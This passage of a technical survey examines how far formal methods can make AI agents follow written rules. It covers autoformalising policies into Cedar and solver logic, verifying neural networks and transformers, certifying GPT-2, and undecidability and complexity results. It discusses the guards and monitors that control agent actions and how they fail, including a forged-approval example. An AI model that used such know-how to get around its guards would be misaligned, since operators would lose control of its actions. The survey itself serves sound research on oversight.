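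Mondl and colleagues tested their method on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy with help from GPT-5.2 and had programmed safeguards for 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl's team replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules, some of which a model had copied from the handmade safeguards instead of the policy text. Of 300 runs on ordinary tasks with those safeguards already active, the Cedar rules blocked 167, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record.

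Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as violations of the parts of the policy that the handmade safeguards left out. This may be right, since two of the rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. But nobody checked the blocks against human judgements of what the policy forbids, and a policy that wrongly blocked every change would have scored slightly higher. The test shows that the generated rules cover a lot of behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the translation is wrong.

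The choice of language can also affect which reading of a rule is easy to express. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so it can apply the per-refund limit using only the current request, but for the per-order limit, other software has to supply the total refunded so far.

AutoCedar puts more of the effort into settling what the rules mean before a model writes the policy. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) give the example of a musician who shares an album through an app, with a written rule that lets band members download any track. The system first proposes a vocabulary. If it gave each user only the role "band member", a member of any band could download this album, and no later check would detect the mistake. A reviewer, either a person or a model, has to catch it at this stage.

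The system then proposes a map of how the sentences relate to each other and a small piece of Cedar code for each requirement, and the reviewer approves or rejects them. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts the reviewer for clarification. It uses the approved pieces to calculate "floors", which are requests the final policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what the policy may allow. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis tool checks it against every floor and ceiling and returns any counterexample, such as a producer downloading a track that is under embargo.

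When Vatsa and colleagues supplied the target themselves, the system produced a policy that met it in all 221 tasks, even with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In another test, the system had to work out the target from an English requirement. Its policy was equivalent to a correct one that it had not seen in 178 of 200 cases. When the same model wrote the policy directly, its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 132 cases.

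Three of the other 22 runs did not finish. In the remaining 19, the policy fully met its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the policy to allow requests that should have been denied. All the errors in completed runs therefore came from translating the English into a target, not from writing code to meet it. These errors occurred even though a model had written the English from structured specifications, which made it unusually explicit.

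Vatsa and colleagues also used requirements documents for a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system. They derived 316 requests from these, and the vocabulary that AutoCedar generated could express 270 of them. The policy decided 268 of the 270 correctly. Direct generation could express 253 requests and decided 109 correctly. None of these tests measured how well human reviewers catch mistakes in the target.

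### Translating the logic back

If there is no correct formalisation to compare with, one way to check a translation is to turn the logic back into English and see whether the meaning has changed. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds another step. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic into English without seeing the original rule, and then translates that English into logic again. An SMT solver looks for a case in which one of the two formulas is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

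They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. They then had the model identify the step that had gone wrong and redo it, up to three times, after which 79% to 86% passed. When Claude located the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

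Passing the check is fairly weak evidence of a good translation. A separate language model compared the original English with the reconstructed English and found that about 16% of the rules that passed had still changed in meaning. That model makes mistakes, so one of the researchers judged 25 formalisations without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that failed, so most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms.

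Some rules kept failing no matter how many times the models tried to repair them. Common causes were exceptions, whose meaning could be reversed when translated from English, and numerical limits that depend on another variable. The per-order refund rule contains both an exception and a limit of this kind.

The check can also miss errors, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out. If the first translation drops a condition, the English made from it will lack the condition too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong. The check can miss a misreading in the same way. Suppose the shop meant to limit the total per order, but the model chose the per-refund reading. Its formula translates back to "each refund above $500 needs a manager's approval", which leads to the same formula again. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026)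 likewise warns that a successful round trip does not always mean the first translation was correct.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, combined back-translation with a test of the rules' behaviour. A model independently translated an airline's customer-service policy into formal rules five times. Another model call saw only the finished rules and described them in English, for comparison with the original policy. The system also compared the rules' decisions in recorded conversations with a model judge's decisions, and revised the rules until the two agreed or the judge was found to be wrong.

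All five versions reached full agreement. But on three new tasks, with 15 trials per version, the agents' success rate ranged from 67% to 100%, while a handwritten policy reached 100%. Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations on one task. The policy being translated offered several grounds for cancelling a booking, and the customer's reason mattered only when the claim relied on travel insurance. The translated rules required an accepted reason, or a fresh confirmation, for every cancellation. The recorded conversations contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge had called all of them violations, so a rule that was too strict still agreed with the judge every time.

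### What can be proved about a formalised rulebook

Once the shop has chosen its formulas, it can try to prove, for example, that they are consistent, meaning that no situation exists in which the rules both require and forbid the same action. The shop's three rules are consistent because they only forbid things, so the assistant could satisfy them all by doing nothing. If the shop adds a rule that customers must get their money back within a day when a product is faulty, a solver will find a conflict. When the buyer of a faulty $700 television asks for a refund while the manager is away, the new rule requires the assistant to pay, but the original rules forbid it.

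A solver can also find unreachable rules, which apply only in cases that other rules forbid. For example, if one rule bans all refunds on gift cards, a second rule that requires approval for gift-card refunds above $100 has no effect. The author of the second rule probably understood the ban differently.

The third useful proof compares two versions of a rulebook. When someone rewrites the shop's rules to make them shorter, a solver can check whether the old and new versions allow exactly the same actions, or whether the new version allows only actions that the old one did. Cedar's tool answers both questions for the policies it supports, covering every request that the vocabulary can express, while testing could only compare the versions on a sample. The analysis is incomplete for some more expressive languages, as Palumbo and colleagues note, so a tool may be unable to answer a question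 about them.

None of these proofs shows that the rulebook means what its writers intended, because each proof works for both the per-refund and the per-order reading. Each reading is internally consistent and has an effect, and a solver can compare either with next year's version.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a criterion for a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. The English policy $N$ and the formal policy $P$ must agree on which actions are allowed in every state that the system can reach. In symbols:

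$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall x:\quad \text{allowed}_N(s,x) \Leftrightarrow \text{allowed}_P(s,x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of reachable states and $x$ is an action. A solver can work out the right-hand side because $P$ is a formula, but someone has to read the English text $N$ to work out the left-hand side. The researchers write that this criterion "is not directly checkable", because natural language can be ambiguous at every level. Any automatic procedure for deciding what $N$ allows is probabilistic, so the check cannot be as certain as a proof.

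They suggest relaxing the criterion in three ways, all of which need more research:

- *Fix the vocabulary.* The shop would define terms such as "manager" and "refund" first, and judge agreement only relative to those definitions.
- *Restrict the language.* Authors would write rules in a limited form of English, or translators would use a limited form of logic, to make the comparison more reliable.
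- *Bound the error.* The translator would come with a guaranteed limit on how far the formal policy can differ from the English.

Better models will misread $N$ less often, and they may flag more ambiguities for clarification. But if nobody at the shop ever considered two $300 refunds on one order, the English rule has no settled meaning in that case, so even a better model cannot write a formula that matches it.

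### The case for formalising anyway

Supporters of formalisation can accept all this and reply that finding the ambiguity is a large part of the benefit. Formalising the rule raises the question of the two $300 refunds before the shop loses any money, and an employee can answer it once for all customers. Otherwise, the model will in effect decide during a conversation, and may decide differently the next day. Correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy also turned up questions that the airline's document had left open.

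*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an explicit policy lets people trace a decision to a stated rule, and that narrowing what the policy allows never lifts an earlier prohibition, as long as the software enforces it correctly. Adding instructions to a prompt offers no such guarantee, and in Eliav's tests, models given more rules broke a larger share of them.

This reply depends on someone noticing the ambiguity, because a solver can show where two readings differ only after both have been written down. ARc's three translations may reveal an ambiguity when they disagree, but if all three rest on the same natural assumption, the shop won't learn of it. The shop would do better to ask a model for several different readings of each rule and have the solver find a case where they give different results. An employee can judge a concrete case, such as two $300 refunds, without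 knowing any logic.

The work also grows with the length of the rulebook. An and colleagues ran their translator on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check large bodies of law by hand, but they still advise against using a formalisation in a safety-critical system without review by a qualified expert, even if it has passed their test. A tired reviewer can approve a wrong rule, and every later proof that relies on it will then prove the wrong thing.

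A shop with three rules can manage the review. It can choose a reading of the refund rule and define what counts as a card number, and software outside the model can then enforce both rules. For the third rule, the shop can formalise the warranty's terms and check the assistant's statements against them. If the assistant writes "your screen is covered" and the warranty excludes accidental damage, the statement does not follow from the terms, and a checker like ARc should flag it. The part of the rule about misleading emphasis is not formalised, so the checker would still pass a reply in which every sentence is correct but the emphasis gives the customer the wrong idea.

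## How are neural networks verified, and how far does this reach for language models?

Once the shop has a formula for a rule, someone still has to show that the network satisfies it. Researchers have built verifiers that can do this for small networks. A verifier reads the network's weights and calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once.

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

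$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The methods are easiest to compare on a tiny network with one input, $x$, and the output $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$. The output is always 0, because the network subtracts a number from itself. Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 0.1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. It is obvious to a person that the network meets this specification, but a verifier has to prove it with a procedure that also works for networks with millions of weights.

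### Exact solving

An exact verifier turns the network into a logical formula for an SMT solver, the kind of program that found the two $300 refunds. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases: the input is at least zero and the output equals it, or the input is negative and the output is zero. The verifier adds the opposite of the specification, here "the output is above 0.1", and the solver searches the input range for a value that satisfies the whole formula. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds for the whole range. With $x$ between 0 and 1, both ReLUs pass $x$ through unchanged, so the output is $x - x = 0$ and the solver finds no solution.

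Verification is difficult because each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a standard test called ACAS Xu in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers about the situation. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but the original checks still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

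### Interval bounds

A much faster but inexact method calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, one layer at a time. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $a - b$ lies between $0 - 1 = -1$ and $1 - 0 = 1$.

In the tiny network, each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give the difference a range from −1 to 1. This range is correct, since it contains the true value of 0, but it is far too wide. The calculation treats the two ReLU outputs as independent, although both come from the same $x$. An output of −1 would require $x$ to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. The method is sound but not complete, and here the verifier has to return "unknown" because it cannot rule out an output above 0.1.

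This slack grows from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such differences and applies ReLU. The true result is still 0, but the interval now runs from 0 to 100. If a neuron in the layer after that adds up 100 of these results, its interval runs from 0 to 10,000.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested interval bounds on a toy transformer with two layers and 1,218 weights. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and each layer contains several attention calculations, called heads, that run side by side. The researchers tried to prove that a head keeps giving the largest share of its attention to the same token when the input changes slightly. Interval bounds proved this in 67.5% of first-layer cases and in no second-layer cases. A search for counterexamples found none in 87.5% of the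 second-layer cases, so the failures there came mostly from loose bounds and not from unstable attention.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input by bounding the neuron's output between two linear functions of $x$ instead of two fixed numbers. For $x$ between 0 and 1, ReLU is linear because it outputs $x$, so the verifier gets $x - x = 0$ and proves the specification immediately.

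The method loses precision when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. Suppose the shop's requirements change and $x$ may now lie anywhere between −1 and 1. No straight line matches ReLU over this range, but two lines can enclose it:

$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}$$

The largest possible difference is the upper line minus the lower one, $\frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$. By the same argument, the smallest is $-\frac{1}{2}$. This range is half as wide as the one from interval bounds, but still too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.1.

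The verifier can choose the slope of the lower line. Lines with a slope of 0 or 1 would also stay below ReLU, but either would again give a range from −1 to 1. The best tools adjust these slopes automatically to make the final range as narrow as possible.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem. In the example, it splits the range at zero. For $x$ between −1 and 0, both ReLUs output 0, and for $x$ between 0 and 1, both output $x$. The difference is exactly 0 in each half, which proves the specification for the full range.

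In general, branch and bound works as follows:

1. The verifier calculates bounds for the current region of inputs.
2. If the bounds meet the specification, that region is finished.
3. If not, the verifier searches the region for a counterexample.
4. If it finds none, it splits the region in two and starts again with each part.

The verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split a neuron into its two cases. For ReLU networks, the verifier will eventually reach a definite answer, so the method is complete as well as sound. But each round of splitting can double the number of regions, so the verifier may run out of time before it finishes.

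### Why attention is harder

Attention adds a complication that ReLU networks don't have, because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. To decide how much a token $j$ contributes, a head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query $q$, with a list for the other token, the key $k_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. Softmax then turns the scores $s_j$ into shares of attention that add up to 1.

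Interval bounds lose precision on products in the same way as on differences. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, they put $x \cdot x$ between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier splits it into its two cases, but a product of two varying numbers stays nonlinear however often the verifier splits its range.

Softmax can loosen the bounds further. Raising one token's score by 3 multiplies its share relative to the other tokens by $e^3$, or about 20, so a loose bound on the scores can give a very loose bound on the shares. Separate ranges for each share also leave out the fact that the shares add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three tokens, whose shares lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the three lower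 limits add up to 1, so the only possible shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always has the largest share.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the main difficulty comes from the product of the query and the keys, not from softmax, as many researchers have thought. If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary within simple regions, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently. The problem becomes hard when the query varies too.

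Ataei also explains that bounding one operation at a time gives such loose bounds because the verifier adds up each operation's worst case, even if no single input could cause all of them together. Ataei's method instead bounds the operations of a head jointly. In tests on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it gave tighter bounds than linear relaxation for every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But each bound covers only one head, and the bounds don't yet combine into a proof about the whole network.

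*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) presents two methods that improve the linear bounds for the products in attention. The first encloses a product between curved surfaces, then draws adjustable flat bounds that touch them. The second blends bounds from earlier work. Both verified many cases that existing tools could not, and the bounds improved more in networks with more layers. This pattern is consistent with the way slack compounds, since slightly tighter bounds in an early layer reduce the error in all the later ones.

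### What the verification competitions show

Teams that build verifiers compare them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues report results on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The networks ranged from 275 weights to 138 million, and the table shows some of them.

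| Benchmark | What the network does | Weights | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generates images of a car at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
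| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest network has more weights than GPT-2, but it contains no attention, and some of its tasks let only one pixel of a photograph change. The image generators are also large, but only five numbers vary. The transformers in the ViT benchmark give a better idea of how much harder attention makes verification. Their designers deliberately used few layers and heads and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the task is to prove that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A language model with a hundred billion weights is more than a million times larger than these transformers.

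By 2026 the competition had grown to eleven teams, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, but the range of network sizes and the transformer classifiers had not changed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still combined linear relaxation with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second.

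The high success rate partly reflects the choice of tasks, since the participating teams vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular track. Proofs can take a lot of computing time even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network classified 83.5% of small test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct answer was stable under tiny changes for only 66% of the images. It had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 6.6% of the attempts.

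Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that exact solvers and bound-based methods so far apply only to small networks. It predicts that further progress will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights.

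### A certificate for GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to certify findings about how models work internally, but they also applied their method to the output of GPT-2. The version they used has 124 million weights, twelve layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They know of no earlier verification of a model this size from input to output.

The first step of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. The researchers tried to certify that the most likely next token stays the same if each of these numbers changes by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. This is an example of local robustness, the property that small changes around one given input do not change a network's answer. If $x^0$ is the original list of numbers and $\text{top}(x)$ is the most likely next token, the claim is:

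$$\text{for every } x:\quad \max_i |x_i - x_i^0| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{top}(x) = \text{top}(x^0)$$

The method has three steps:

1. It approximates the network near $x^0$ by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error in the approximation.
2. It uses this function to check that the top token stays ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens.
3. For the other 50,237 tokens, it estimates how far the network's final internal list of numbers can move, and checks that this movement could not lift any of them to the top.

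They tested 50 inputs at each of three sizes of change. They also attacked each input with 2,000 random changes and a directed search for a change that would alter the top token. The last column shows how often the attack failed.

| Largest change $\varepsilon$ | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each certificate took about 22 seconds. Most of the drop in the last row comes from the third step, since 90% of the inputs passed the check against the 19 closest competitors.

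The third step estimates its bound instead of proving it. The researchers tried 20 random changes, measured the largest movement and multiplied it by a safety factor of 2.0. But the embedding of even a single token has 768 numbers, so the region around it has $2^{768}$ corners, and 20 samples can easily miss the worst one. The error allowance in the first step is also based on samples.

An earlier version used a safety factor of 1.5 and certified two inputs for which the attack found a change that altered the top token. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed both errors but lowered the certified share in the last row from 54% to 40%. With the new factor, the attack found no counterexample to any certificate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the factor to remove errors on these same inputs.

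Zhang and colleagues still describe their certificates as sound because a proven bound on the approximation error exists and could replace the estimate. In their test on a toy four-layer transformer, the proven bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate and grew roughly tenfold with each layer. With twelve layers, it would probably be too loose to certify much. The published certificates for GPT-2 are therefore not sound in the usual sense. They are strong evidence of stability, and the method may lead to a proof if someone finds a tighter bound.

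### How far this is from a rulebook

Even if the GPT-2 result were fully proven, it would show only that one output token stays the same for inputs close to the one tested, which is much less than the shop needs. A 300-token reply would need 300 such certificates, which would take almost two hours at 22 seconds each. The certificates would apply only if the software always picked the most likely token instead of sampling.

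The certificates would also show only that the reply is stable, not that it follows the rules. If the assistant pays out $900 on a forged approval, a robustness proof would show that it still pays out $900 after any tiny change to the embeddings.

Another problem is that customers type words and cannot make tiny changes to embeddings. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between tokens in BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model. The two closest tokens were 0.030 apart, which is 30 times the change of 0.001, and the typical distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106. In that model, a change of 0.001 cannot turn one message into another, so the proof would not cover even a typing error. The researchers intend their certificates for attackers who can manipulate embeddings directly.

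Larger regions do contain other messages, but these may not have the same meaning. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Their example is the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a chatbot has to recognise as a question about whether it is human. A language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has a different meaning. If a region contains both sentences, proving that the network treats them alike also proves that it gets at least one of them wrong.

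The refund rule would have the same difficulty. "The manager has approved this" and "the manager has not approved this" differ by one word but call for different actions, while a Portuguese translation of the same request calls for the same action but may have a very different embedding. A useful region would therefore have to exclude some nearby inputs and include some distant ones.

Casadio and colleagues found that small regions around single sentences cover few new sentences, and that enlarging the regions to cover more makes them harder to verify. They improved both coverage and ease of verification by generating several rephrasings of a sentence and drawing a box around all of their embeddings.

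The safeNLP benchmark in the competition uses such boxes. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is reduced to 30 numbers, and a small network then decides whether, for example, the sentence asks if the chatbot is human. The verifier has to prove that this network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and it does not apply to a customer's new wording if that wording lands outside the box.

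Zhang and colleagues drew a similar region around five rephrasings of a sentence. It stretched up to 3,500 times as far as their usual regions, but they certified only the attention in the first layer of BERT-tiny.

For the card-number rule, the shop could try to avoid judgements about meaning by specifying that after fifteen digits in a row, the most likely next token never starts with a digit. The region would have to allow any token in all the earlier positions, so it would have to contain the embedding of every token in the dictionary. A proof would then cover every conversation of a given length, including gibberish. But bounds get looser as regions grow. The certified share for GPT-2 fell from 98% to 40% when the allowed change quadrupled, and a region containing the whole dictionary would be far larger than that.

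Proofs about wide ranges of inputs do exist in other fields. The ACAS Xu specifications cover large parts of the possible situations between two aircraft, and the cersyve benchmark covers every state of some simple control systems within set limits. These systems have two to six inputs, each a physical quantity such as speed, so an engineer can describe the relevant cases with a few inequalities. Nobody has a comparable description of all the messages in which a customer falsely claims to have approval. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers still lack adequate mathematical models of the space of tokens and of changes in meaning.

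### From the verified network to the one that runs

Even if someone solved all these problems and proved that the shop's model follows a rule, the running system may differ from the one in the proof. The proof would cover a particular set of weights and usually a particular kind of arithmetic, and the running system may use different ones.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 2025 competition, the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke the specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth, and two tools swapped places between the two rankings. For 2026, the organisers specified which software version decides such cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that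 the verdict can still depend on numerical details when an input lies extremely close to the boundary.

A verifier can allow for rounding by proving the specification with a margin to spare. PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor. The order in which a chip adds numbers also affects the result, as the example from Szász and colleagues showed, but a margin can cover every order at once. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the rounding error is at most about

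$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error in a single addition. In 32-bit arithmetic $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so for 1,000 numbers the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. This is small, but it enters at every layer and grows like any other slack. Many deployed language models also use 16-bit or even shorter formats for much of their work, and the rounding errors there are thousands of times larger.

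Batching makes the order of addition hard to predict. A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect how the chip divides up its sums. The same message may therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. All later tokens depend on that choice, so the model may grant a refund in one case and refuse it in the other. Either the proof must cover every batch size, or the operator must use software that always adds numbers in the same order, which usually makes the model slower.

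Updates are a bigger problem, because a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones. Suppose a developer retrains the tiny network and its output becomes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(0.8x)$. For $x = 1$ the output is 0.2, which breaks the limit of 0.1. A proof about the shop's assistant would likewise no longer apply after the shop fine-tuned it on recent conversations, or after an operator compressed its weights to save memory.

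If a small network's weights change, the verifier can be run again, often in only minutes. A proof can also cover a range of weights. NNV, another tool in the competition, supports small changes to the weights. This may help with compression but probably not with retraining, because retraining can change every weight.

A shop that rents its model from a provider can't run the verifier or keep the model fixed, because the provider holds the weights and may replace them at any time. The provider would have to run the verifier, state which version the proof covers, and keep serving that version for as long as the shop relies on the proof.

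## What do theorems on computability and complexity rule out?

Today's verifiers cannot handle the shop's model, but that does not show the task is impossible. Computability theory identifies questions that no algorithm can answer, however fast computers become. Complexity theory measures how much time and memory a question requires. Both fields have results about neural networks and the guards around them, but each result holds only under specific conditions, and a shop's assistant meets only some of them.

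### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm that always halts answers it correctly in every case. For example, whether a number is even is decidable. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever is undecidable. Running the program does not settle the question, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

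The proof supposes that someone has written a program called Halts, which takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then use Halts to write another program, Contrary. Given the code of a program, Contrary uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts reports that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. Now suppose someone runs Contrary on its own code. If Halts reports that Contrary stops, Contrary loops forever, and if Halts reports that Contrary loops forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

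Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every question about what programs do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for programs that perform actions. Suppose the shop has a model write scripts that process refunds, and wants a checker that decides whether a script will ever pay out more than $500 without approval. For any program $P$, one can write a script that first runs $P$ without performing any action and then, if $P$ halts, pays out $900 without approval. This script breaks the rule exactly when $P$ halts, so a checker that was right about every script would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any rule that depends only on a script's actions, as long as some scripts break the rule and others don't.

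Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every script. A proof about one script is still possible, just as the seL4 proof covers one kernel. The shop can also make the question decidable by restricting the scripts. If every script stops within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, the checker can simulate each script until it stops and record what the script does.

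A neural network is restricted in a similar way, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for a context of a given length and then stops. The halting problem therefore does not directly apply to a single run. Verification is still difficult because the verifier has to cover all the inputs.

### How hard networks are to verify

Verification is NP-complete even for a simple ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a counterexample to a specification is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

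A well-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It gives a list of conditions, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets them all. A ReLU network can evaluate such a list. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition above, the network calculates

$$c_1 = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + (1-b) + c)\big)$$

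This is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also calculates a penalty of $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable $x$, which is zero when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. With $m$ conditions, the output is

$$y = c_1 + \dots + c_m - (m-1) - \text{(sum of the penalties)}$$

The output $y$ reaches 1 if and only if every condition holds and every input is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that $y$ stays below 1 therefore proves that the conditions have no solution. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has found one.

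Transformers add another difficulty because they take inputs of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return a single number. An encoder accepts a text if the number is 1. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

Nearly every verification task contains this problem. Suppose the shop uses an encoder to approve refund requests and wants to prove that it never approves one without an entry from the manager. The shop must show that no text without the entry gets a 1.

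Sälzer and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether an idealised encoder, which calculates with unlimited precision and reads texts of any length, accepts at least one text. They built encoders that accept a text only if it describes a valid arrangement of tiles, in which each tile matches its neighbours. Attention can check this because it can compare a tile with its neighbour in the next row even if the two are far apart in the text. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid arrangement exists, so no algorithm can decide for every such encoder whether it accepts any text. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

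On real hardware, each number has a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable. The encoder can represent only a limited number of positions, so its information about position eventually repeats. But for encoders with fixed-width numbers and arbitrary position information, the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

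*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head takes its information from only one token, the one with the highest score. It proves that two problems about these transformers are EXPSPACE-complete, which means that solving them in general takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The first problem, emptiness, is whether a transformer accepts no text at all. The second, equivalence, is whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. A developer who wants to prove that compressing a model has not changed its decisions faces the equivalence problem.

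| Network | Inputs | Deciding whether it accepts any input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed size | NP-complete |
| Encoder with unlimited precision | Any length | Undecidable |
| Encoder with fixed-width numbers | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in some settings |
| Transformer with one-token attention | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Encoder with a length limit | Up to the limit | Decidable, but NP-complete |

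The last row gives difficulty as a function of the limit itself. If difficulty is instead measured against the number of digits in the limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a limit of a million tokens has only seven digits.

These simplified transformers use one-token attention, while commercial language models use softmax to spread attention over many tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that limits on what one-token attention can express also apply to softmax attention with fixed precision. They add that applying their own results to fixed-precision arithmetic assumes a fixed order of calculation, which a busy server may not follow.

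### Why small transformers can be so hard to analyse

Bergsträßer and colleagues traced the difficulty of verifying even a small transformer to succinctness, its ability to describe a very complicated set of texts. In their central example, a transformer whose size grows only moderately with a number $N$ can check whether a text contains a correct count up to about $2^{2^N}$.

The transformer can do this without storing the count, because the text contains all the numbers and the transformer only has to check that each one follows from the one before. Take $N = 2$. Two bits make four addresses: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The text writes each number with four bits and puts an address in front of each bit. The number seven, or 0111 in binary, becomes

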